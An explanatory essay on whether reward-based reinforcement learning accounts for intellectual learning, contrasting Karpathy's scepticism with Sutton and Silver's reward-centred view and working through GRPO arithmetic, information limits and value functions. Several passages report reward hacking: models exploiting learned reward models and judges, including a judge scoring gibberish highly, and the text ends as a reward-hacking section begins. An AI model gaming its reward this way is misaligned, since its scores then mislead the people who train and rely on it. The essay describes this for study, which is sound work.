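# Does reinforcement learning from reward functions describe intellectual learning in humans and machines?

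## The claim and the kinds of learning it compares

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule gives the result a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Psychologists call a similar process operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat actions that bring it food. RL has produced programs that beat the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go. AI companies also use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. At first they used it mainly to produce answers that people liked better, and since about 2024 they have used it on a large scale to improve the models' mathematics and programming.

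Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) is a good account of intellectual learning, which means gaining concepts, knowledge and problem-solving skill rather than skill in movement. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, thinks that people hardly use RL for intellectual learning and that machines will need something better. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, and his former student David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, think that learning from reward and experience is the basis of intelligence. The disagreement is partly about minds and partly a result of using "RL" for two rather different procedures.

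### The basic loop

A creature with four neurons is enough to show how reinforcement learning works. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) simulates a swimmer called a spark, with two neurons for eyes and two that move its flippers. Three numbers determine its behaviour: the strength of the connections that stay on one side of the body, the strength of those that cross over, and a drive that sets its speed in the dark. The aim is to keep the spark in the light. Before each trial, the program changes the three numbers slightly at random. It then moves them further in the direction of that change if the spark collects more light than on earlier trials, and in the opposite direction if it collects less. The spark never sees a demonstration of good swimming, and no signal identifies which stroke went wrong.

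The technical vocabulary maps onto this directly. What the eyes register is the situation, and a flipper stroke is an action. The three numbers define the *policy*, the learner's rule for choosing its next action. The rule that turns a trial into a number, here the amount of light, is the *reward function*. One complete trial is an attempt (the technical literature says "rollout" or "trajectory"). In general the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

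$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The formula doesn't specify where the reward comes from. Sutton calls the choice of reward arbitrary: a chess player's reward is winning, and a squirrel's may have to do with nuts. This freedom makes RL very general, but somebody, or evolution, has to supply the reward function. The learner will then increase whatever the function measures, even if its designer intended something else.

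### Learning without a reward

If a skilled spark already exists, a programmer could record what it sees and how its flippers move, then train a beginner to make the same strokes in the same situations. This is called *imitation learning*. It is usually much faster than learning from reward because it gives the beginner a right answer at every step instead of one score per trial. But it requires a demonstrator, and a beginner that only copies can't discover that the demonstrator's technique is poor.

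Language models begin with a version of this on a huge scale, called *pretraining*. The model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses no reward function in the ordinary sense, because the text itself contains the correct next token.

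In September 2025, Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated in *Richard Sutton* whether next-token prediction is imitation or something closer to learning from experience. Patel suggested that a model learns from surprise when it guesses the next token, sees the real one and adjusts. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, because it is what the model ought to say, and that the model does not predict what the world will do in response. Patel seems right about training, where the text is what the model predicts. Sutton's argument is stronger once the model is in use, because a user's unexpected reply becomes part of the text the model reads but does not change its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned.

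Another kind of learning uses the learner's own prediction errors. Before each stroke, the spark could forecast how bright the view from each eye will be afterwards. After every stroke, it could then learn from the size and direction of its error, without a demonstrator or a reward. A spark that learned only in this way would come to know a great deal about what its flippers do, but it would have no reason to swim towards the light. It would need a goal to put that knowledge to use, so designers often combine prediction with goals.

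### The broad and the narrow sense of reinforcement learning

The spark is about as simple as a reward learner can be, and most of what RL researchers study is richer. Take chess, where the reward comes only at the end of the game. A player who had to wait for the result before learning anything would learn slowly. Sutton's remedy, which he worked out decades ago under the name temporal difference learning, is a *value function*: a learned prediction of future reward from the present situation. When the player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and that rise reinforces the capture at once, many moves before the game is over. In symbols the learning signal is

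$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the forecast before the move, $V(s')$ the forecast after it, and $r$ any reward received in between. The quantity $\delta$ is the *reward prediction error*. It is zero when things go exactly as well as expected.

In the broad sense, RL means learning to act in ways that increase reward over time, using any internal mechanism that helps. It includes agents that learn a value function and agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it.

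AI companies have come to rely on a much narrower form of RL for language models, called *outcome-based RL*. The model writes a complete attempt at a problem, a checker scores the attempt once at the end, and training makes every token in it more or less likely according to that score. When the score comes from a mechanical check, such as a matching answer, a passed test or an accepted proof, engineers call it a *verifiable reward*. This method is structurally closer to the four-neuron spark than to the chess player, although the model it adjusts is far more capable to begin with.

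Patel put the same example to Karpathy and Sutton, and their answers show how much the distinction matters. Somebody founds a company and learns only after ten years whether it has succeeded. Patel remarked to Karpathy that the founder will have gained a lot of wisdom by then, and that it cannot have come from raising or lowering the probability of everything she did in a decade. Karpathy agreed and took the case to show that people do not use RL. Patel asked Sutton how a reward learner could cope with such a long wait. Sutton replied that value functions serve this purpose, because each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and the rise rewards the steps that led to it.

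These answers are compatible. Neither Karpathy nor Sutton believes that a single success-or-failure signal after ten years could teach a founder much. Karpathy takes "RL" to mean the outcome-based kind, while Sutton means the broad kind and thinks his field answered the objection long ago. But a value function only gives a number for how well things are going, whereas a founder who looks back on a failed product launch can say what went wrong and why, and can draw a lesson for a quite different business. It is an open question whether learning values and predictions can produce that sort of review or whether it needs another kind of learning.

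### Karpathy's position

Karpathy was already criticising reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard method, in an August 2024 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). In this method, engineers train a second model to predict which answers human raters will like and use its output as the reward. Karpathy called that reward "just a vibe check" that stands in for solving the problem correctly, and said that a model soon learns to exploit the difference. He added that nobody had yet convincingly run real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale, because objective rewards for open-ended work are so hard to obtain.

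Verifiable rewards addressed part of this complaint within a few months, at least for mathematics and code, and Karpathy turned to other criticisms. In July 2025 he wrote on X that he expected RL to keep yielding gains but doubted that it was the full story, since a task lasting hours would still be scored with a single number. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports a blunter post from the following month, in which he called reward functions "super sus" (very suspect), easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem-solving. He wrote that people have far more powerful and efficient ways of learning, which nobody has yet properly invented for machines and scaled up. In the same post he was hopeful about letting models act in digital environments and see the consequences, so he objects to using reward as the teaching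 signal but not to learning from experience.

Karpathy made the case at length to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said, "I actually kind of think humans don't really use RL", but made an exception for simple motor tasks, such as throwing a ball at a hoop. He attributed much of what looks like learning in animals to evolution and the maturing of the brain. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which trial and error could not explain.

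His example of how machines learn has since become the standard one. A model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times, three attempts reach the right answer, and training then reinforces everything in those three, including the wrong turns. He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review which parts of it were good and which were bad. Similarly, he sees a book less as a text to absorb than as a set of prompts for thinking and for talking with friends. He said readers gain knowledge by working through the material, and that language models had no equivalent process.

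One possible repair is to score each step instead of the whole attempt, but Karpathy said that nobody knows how to assign partial credit automatically and well. When laboratories use another language model as the judge, he said, training tends to produce answers that exploit the judge's errors; he had seen one judge give full marks to gibberish. The two complaints are therefore linked, because a final check against an answer key is hard to exploit but provides little information, and a more informative judgement is easier to exploit.

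Karpathy was not calling for researchers to abandon RL. When he called it "terrible", he also said that "everything that we had before it is much worse", because earlier training merely imitated people. RL lets a model improve on problems for which no expert has written out a solution, and sometimes find solutions that no human would have thought of. He expected the field to need several more advances of comparable size, probably along the lines of review and reflection. He also said that his view of what animals do was no reason for researchers to avoid RL. His evidence about people comes from everyday observation and an engineer's sense of what the algorithms are doing, not from experiments.

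Karpathy has become more positive about RL in machines. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that training on verifiable rewards had led models to develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, without anyone designing them. In April 2026 he told an audience of company founders, in the talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), that RL in a verifiable domain is technology that "just works". Anyone with enough varied practice tasks and a reliable check can use it. He also thought that almost everything could be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested a council of model judges for tasks like writing. This seems slightly at odds with his warning six months earlier that models trained against such judges will almost certainly end up fooling them.

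In the same part of the talk, Karpathy tried to explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. He said a leading model could rework 100,000 lines of code and still advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car. He thought models were most capable at tasks where laboratories can check the answers and have also chosen to train them. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a language model wrote from the talk and he read through before posting, also cites the coverage of the training data and the economic value of the task. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to work on pretraining, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

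This is a higher estimate of what outcome-based RL can do for machines on tasks with checkable answers. It does not affect his claim about people, and it is consistent with his belief that better methods remain to be found, since a method can work well and still be inefficient.

### The case for reward and experience

The boldest statement of the opposing view is *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. CoRecursive's *The Bitter Lesson*, a podcast episode on the history of the field, summarises the paper's claim as saying that all of intelligence comes down to a system maximising a reward. The paper argues that even a simple goal requires many abilities in a complicated world. To get enough food, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, designers need not build in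 perception, memory and social understanding as separate goals, because a system that is good enough at maximising reward will acquire them as means to that goal. The paper applies the same reasoning to language, generalisation and even imitation.

If imitation is among the things a reward maximiser will pick up, then evidence that people learn by copying does not by itself refute the hypothesis. But this breadth also makes the hypothesis a weak account of how anyone learns algebra. It describes what the pursuit of reward could eventually produce and doesn't guarantee any limit on how much experience that would take. Karpathy's complaint is largely about the amount of experience learning requires.

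In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems cannot go much further by copying human language and judgements, and should learn from the consequences of their own actions. They propose rewards grounded in the world, such as a measured change in a patient's health, instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. The Decoder groups Karpathy with Silver and Sutton as critics of training that only copies people. They do share that criticism, but they disagree about what should come next. Han et al. (2025), in *Position*, propose using reward even earlier, in pretraining itself, starting with artificial tasks that teach a model to reason before it is trained on natural language.

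Sutton told Patel that intelligence is about a lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward, and about changing the actions to increase the reward. He described an agent with four parts.

- The *policy* settles what to do in the present situation.
- The *value function* estimates how well things are going, and its rises and falls adjust the policy.
- *Perception* builds up the agent's sense of where it is now.
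- The *world model* predicts what will follow from an action. It includes physics, and also more abstract knowledge, such as how one gets from California to Edmonton.

The fourth part bears most on the dispute. Sutton said explicitly that the agent learns its world model by doing things and seeing what happens, not from reward. It uses everything it senses, and reward is a small but crucial part of that. Patel had been pressing him on whether a reward carries enough information to teach a newcomer everything about a job, and Sutton in effect replied that nobody should expect it to.

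This protects Sutton's position from the complaint that a reward carries too little information. It also makes the position less clear, because if the agent gets most of its knowledge by predicting and being corrected, then reward directs the learning but supplies only a modest share of what is learned. Karpathy could accept that and still hold that reward functions are a bad way to teach intellectual skill. He thinks that imitating internet text is a practical substitute for evolution, which brings a system to the level where RL becomes useful. Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to begin, because a system that only predicts text has no goal, and without a goal there is no fact about which answer is right, so later experience has nothing to correct. He even denies that imitation is a basic process of learning in animals or infants.

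Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Language models further trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he argued that they surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that they had a goal but thought mathematics was a special case. Its rules are known in advance, so working out a proof is like planning, whereas an agent in the physical world must discover the consequences of its actions. The distinction is fair, but Sutton concedes a lot by making it, because mathematics is as intellectual as any skill and is the one where imitation followed by outcome-based RL has done best.

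Sutton's own programme also has a gap, which he acknowledges. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that no system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that a counterexample might exist. DeepMind's MuZero looks like one, since it learned to predict the course of board games and Atari games and used those predictions to search ahead. Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. Even if only the narrower claim holds, the complete four-part agent is still a design. Sutton's examples of success, such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, show its parts working in games.

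Both men have recently started companies to pursue the idea. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026), Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence through RL and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

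### Four claims in one

Karpathy's scepticism is usually quoted as a single opinion. It contains at least four, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Reward functions are fragile: a learner that pushes hard on one will find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
2. A final reward teaches too little: one number at the end of a long attempt cannot show which steps were good.
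3. People do not learn intellectual skills this way.
4. Better methods exist to be found.

One of these claims can apply where another doesn't. An answer key for arithmetic is very hard to cheat, so the first claim has little force there, but the second applies in full. A value function that scores every move might reduce the second problem but worsen the first, if the learner can exploit errors in the scores. The fourth claim is hard to test, because failing to find a better method never proves that there isn't one. Its supporters need to produce a method and compare it with RL using the same resources.

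The third claim is about humans, and it could be true even if RL works well in machines. A data centre can attempt the same problem several hundred times in parallel, which a student cannot do, and the waste may not matter if the attempts use little enough compute. How hard the claim is to establish depends on what "reinforcement learning" means. Nobody in this debate thinks that people learn physics by receiving one mark at the end and strengthening every thought that came before it. But only experiments on people can settle whether value estimates and reward prediction errors, alongside much else, help them learn it.

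## How much a single final reward can teach

Karpathy told Patel that training a model on final results is like "sucking supervision through a straw". The final score is a noisy guide to which steps were good, and it carries very little information. Extra attempts reduce the noise but take more computation. The lack of information is harder to overcome, although it matters less if the model has already learned a lot.

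### From a score to a change in the model

AI companies usually apply outcome-based RL through a *policy gradient*, a rule for turning scores into changes in a model's weights. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token $y_t$, after reading the problem $x$ and writing the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. If a complete attempt $y$ earns the reward $R(y)$, the expected reward $J$ rises fastest when the weights move in the direction

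$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The term after $R(y)$ is the change in the weights that would make one token more likely, and the reward scales that change. $R(y)$ doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in the attempt gets the same multiplier, whether it belongs to the decisive idea or to a mistake.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule would learn only from successes. Engineers therefore subtract the score that the model typically gets on the problem, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheap way to calculate it, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

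$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports using 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per step to train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL without first copying worked solutions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

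### A hundred attempts at one problem

In Karpathy's example, 3 of 100 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct, so the mean reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 0.171$. Every token in a correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of $0.97/0.171 \approx +5.69$, and every token in a wrong one gets $-0.03/0.171 \approx -0.18$. In general, if a fraction $q$ of the attempts is correct, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which follow from the pass/fail case in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025).

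Now suppose that the model often makes a useless detour, such as trying a few small cases that lead nowhere. The detour appears in 2 of the 3 correct attempts and in 65 of the 97 wrong ones, or about two-thirds of each. If each appearance counts equally, its total credit is

$$2 \times 5.69 - 65 \times 0.176 \approx -0.06.$$

A single final reward can teach almost nothing. Karpathy is right that each successful attempt reinforces its own wrong turns, but the same wrong turns also appear in the failed attempts, where training discourages them.

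With only three successes, though, the balance easily fails. If all three contain the detour, its credit is about +5.63 and training wrongly reinforces it. When two-thirds of attempts contain the detour regardless of their result, this happens in $(2/3)^3$ of cases, or about 30%. In another 4% of cases, none of the successes contains the detour and training wrongly discourages it. These errors average out to zero over many groups, because the average push on any choice has the same sign as that choice's effect on the chance of success, and a useless detour has no effect.

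So the objection is about noise and the number of attempts needed to reduce it. With three correct attempts, the share that contains the detour typically differs from the true two-thirds by 27 percentage points. With 300 correct attempts, the typical error is under 3 points, but getting that many takes 10,000 attempts at a 3% success rate. Cutting the noise by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many attempts. Even unlimited averaging would not remove this detour, because the detour wastes time without affecting the answer, whereas a student who went back over the solution would cross it out.

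Real groups are often much smaller than a hundred. At a 3% success rate, 61% of groups of 16 contain no success. Every attempt in such a group has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes training that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the group's size and the variety of its rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. A success gets an advantage of 1 when half the attempts succeed, but 5.69 when 3% do.

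Averaging also requires a task that the model can repeat from the same starting point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a good practice task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A laboratory can give a thousand agents their own copies of a program, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A lawyer can't rerun a trial to find out which argument won it. When nobody can repeat an attempt, it is almost impossible to tell from the final result which steps produced it.

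### Counting the bits

Even with the noise averaged away, a pass or fail gives the model limited information, which information theory measures in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The philosopher Toby Ord used this measure to compare RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

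Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass/fail result gives at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a reasoning attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He thinks a million tokens is realistic for a task that would take a skilled person over an hour. He concludes that moving to RL cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

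The full bit is available only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of $p$, the average information in a result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For Karpathy's problem, $p = 0.03$ and $H(p) \approx 0.19$ bits. Each of the three successes carries about 5 bits because success is rare, and each of the 97 failures carries about 0.04 bits, so all hundred attempts together yield at most about 19 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the same number of tokens late in pretraining would provide around 3 million bits.

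Patel makes a related comparison in *bits per sample* for an answer of one token. A learner who is told the right token gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given that token. A learner who guesses and hears only "right" or "wrong" gains $H(p)$ bits on average. For an untrained model with 100,000 possible tokens, the first figure is about 17 bits and the second about 0.0002 bits. The two are equal at a success rate of 50%, and above that Patel's curves show RL gaining more. That advantage is an artefact, since anyone who knows the right answer also knows whether a guess was right. But Patel's main point, that a model has to be fairly good at a task before it can learn much from pass/fail results, is still correct. This is one reason why pretraining comes first and why engineers match RL problems to a model's ability. It also helps explain why programs can learn games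 successfully by playing against themselves, since an equal opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

John Schulman and colleagues turned the estimate into a short proof in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. A basic policy-gradient update $G$ is the advantage multiplied by a gradient that depends only on what the model wrote. The model wrote it before it saw the result, so only the advantage can bring in anything new about the reward function $R$:

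$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}).$$

The left side is the information the update provides about the reward function, given everything that came before. The right side is the information in the advantage, which is about one bit for a pass/fail result, regardless of the model's size. Schulman and colleagues add that this may hold only for policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learns to predict what it observes, as Sutton's would, could learn far more from each attempt.

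Ord's numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn less than they allow in either kind of training. Scores for partial success would raise the limit for RL, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. A bit from RL also tends to be more useful than one from pretraining, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever is. He guesses that the shortage of information will make RL's gains narrow, so that models become very good at the tasks in their training but gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that pretraining produced.

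### What a few bits can change

A reward that conveys little information can still improve performance a lot if the learner already has most of the knowledge the task requires. One bit can tell a bilingual speaker which language to use, but it can't teach anyone either language. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows formally that choosing the best of eight trained models conveys at most three bits about the test that decided the choice, yet a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. In other tasks, more reward does require more information. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised decision problem in which every unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about an unknown quantity. To predict performance from Ord's ceiling, one therefore has to know how much information the task requires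 beyond what the learner already has.

A single final reward seems to teach a well-pretrained model very little when it practices school mathematics. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small add-on. They used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the results could supply at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, ample room for that information, and it learned as well as a version in which RL could change every parameter. When the same team trained models to imitate large sets of text, small add-ons fell behind as they ran out of room.

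In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further, using RL to adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on school word problems rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. Training the same 13 and 120 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave only 83% and 84%. Their explanation resembles the arithmetic of the detour. Over many fresh attempts, features that help with the answer correlate with reward, while irrelevant features cancel out. A worked solution doesn't mark which features matter, so a model that imitates it has to use capacity on the author's phrasing as well as the method.

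Twenty-six bytes can't hold a course in arithmetic, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps towards longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers to reach the same level. All the tests were in mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that a final reward can efficiently draw out a skill a model nearly has, but not that it can teach an unfamiliar one.

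The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord, offers a broader explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He was puzzled that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does. He argues that RL supplies few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. As evidence, he says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives a signal on every token, works less well than a policy gradient.

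Calling the reward pure signal overstates its quality, because the update applies a single result to thousands of tokens that mostly had no effect on it. This causes the noise in Karpathy's example. Millidge partly concedes this in a footnote, and he presents the whole theory as speculative. He also accepts Ord and Patel's point that RL can move a model only a short way from what it can already do, so it could not teach a language from scratch. He thinks this is why older programs needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple Atari games, while a person, who can already see and act, learns them in minutes. For the same reason, laboratories now often add "mid-training" on examples of the desired behaviour before RL begins.

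A small update also leaves the model little room to memorise the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this limit to prove a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary from the investment firm behind the work, the team compressed what a 4-billion-parameter model had learned into a few kilobytes. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 9–51% above the untrained model's measured accuracy.

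But training the tiny update directly with RL did not give the best result. The team got that by first running RL with a much larger update and then training the small one to match the result token by token. Leaving out that second stage cut the guarantee by about 15% on average. Bridgewater AIA Labs attributes the difference to the sparse reward, which provides only one bit at a time and can make even a solution of a few kilobytes hard to find.

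### Small changes and old skills

Patel later thought that RL's low information content might be an advantage. He argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model is less likely to lose what it already knows if training changes only what the result requires. People add new skills throughout their lives without losing most of the old ones, but neural networks often fail at this, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

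Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that models forget less when trained by RL than when trained to imitate supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by RL with a pass/fail reward and others by imitation, then tested them on unrelated skills. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by RL had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost a good deal, most of all after training in mathematics.

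The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment on classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, and for 71% in the language models. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes predicted forgetting consistently. RL keeps the model close to the original because it trains on the model's own attempts, strengthening answers that the model was already somewhat likely to give. Imitation may move the model towards an equally good answer in a quite different style.

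The digit experiment also weakens Patel's explanation. The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the model's original guesses and trained a model to imitate those. It forgot even less than the RL model, although a full label for every image is a much denser signal than a pass or a fail. Training a model to imitate the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. So staying close to the original model protects old skills, and that doesn't require sparse feedback. A method with richer feedback could in principle keep this benefit, which is one attraction of self-distillation. But staying close also limits what a model can learn, because a learner that improves by sampling its own attempts can't reinforce a solution it never produces.

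### Forecasting the result along the way

Sutton's method for handling a distant reward, *temporal-difference learning*, uses the reward prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, to make the step just taken more or less likely. It also uses the error to correct the forecast through $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

Corrections to the forecasts spread backwards from the final reward. For example, a learner might pass through situation A, then B, then win a reward of 1. All forecasts start at zero, the learning rate is $\alpha = 0.1$, and there is no discount for delay ($\gamma = 1$). After the first win, the forecast for B rises to 0.1 and the forecast for A stays at zero. On the second run, the learner reaches B, where the forecast is now 0.1, so the forecast for A rises to 0.01 before the learner wins again. After enough runs,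 both forecasts approach 1.

Now suppose that a model has learned good forecasts for Karpathy's problem. One of its three successful attempts might go like this, again with $\gamma = 1$:

| Step | Forecast before | Forecast after | Reward | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries small cases that lead nowhere | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the right substitution | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.37 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.35 |
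| Notices the slip and corrects it | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.40 | 0 (finished) | 1 | +0.60 |

The errors add up to 0.97, the final reward minus the opening forecast. GRPO starts from the same 0.97, divides it by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token. Temporal-difference learning splits the 0.97 among the steps, so the detour gets nothing and the slip gets a penalty, even though the attempt succeeded. The learner doesn't need hundreds of other attempts at this problem to assign credit this way.

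However, the method depends on accurate forecasts. These come from the results of earlier attempts, so the method pools old evidence about the reward but adds no new evidence. If the value function gives small cases too high a value, the method will reward the detour every time, and the error won't average out.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that it is hard to train language models to make good forecasts. Its researchers compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that, unlike GRPO, trains a value function. A setting in PPO, $\lambda$, controls how much it relies on the forecasts between one step and the next. At the common setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems. At 1.0, where it compares each forecast directly with the final result, it nearly caught up. PPO therefore did best when it relied least on the step-by-step forecasts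 that are supposed to be its advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* offers a plausible reason. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so half a solution is a weak guide to whether the final answer will be right. The value function is also usually about as large as the model itself, so training it takes considerable compute.

This was one comparison, on a model with 16 billion parameters, and a better value function might have changed the result. But Millidge reports the same pattern more generally. Value functions work well in games, but adding them to language models gives worse results than GRPO. Sutton's answer to the problem of distant rewards is sound in theory and has a long record in games, but for written reasoning it still depends on a value function that nobody has found easy to build.

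### Marking each step

A teacher who marks every line of a solution gives more information than one who marks only the answer. Researchers call marking each step *process supervision*. Twenty steps, each marked right or wrong, could supply up to 20 bits instead of 1. The marks could also discourage detours that waste time without changing the result, which a final reward alone does not do. Karpathy doubted the approach because, he said, nobody knows how to produce such marks automatically. DeepSeek tried to do so and ran into the same problem.

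It is often unclear where one step of an argument ends and the next begins. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is even harder, because people are too slow to mark millions of solutions and DeepSeek found that automatic marking by models may not be good enough. An incorrect step may also be useful if it shows why an approach fails, so even an accurate mark for correctness would not fully measure a step's contribution.

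Tree search can estimate that contribution without a human marker. The model stops partway through a solution, tries several continuations from that point and counts how many succeed. If 2 of 16 continuations succeed before a step and 10 of 16 after it, the step probably helped. Testing 16 continuations at each of 20 steps would take 320 continuations for a single attempt. DeepSeek used a learned value function to guide a search of this kind, as AlphaGo had done, but found that text branches far more widely than a board game. Limiting the number of branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and the value function was again hard to train. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that these problems don't mean the approach can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into training, giving each intermediate step its own estimated value.

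The other way to mark steps with little effort is to train a model as the judge, but a model that learns from such a judge also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek found step-scoring models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It trained R1-Zero to reason using mechanical checks of the answer and its format, with no learned judge for either steps or final answers. These checks gave the model little information about its reasoning but were much harder to exploit.

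## How reward functions fail in theory, in experiments and in use

A check that is hard to exploit is useful only if it measures what its designer wants. Some goals can't be written as a reward function. More often, a suitable reward function exists, but the designer writes a slightly different one, and the learner scores highly without doing what the designer intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

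### Which goals a reward can express

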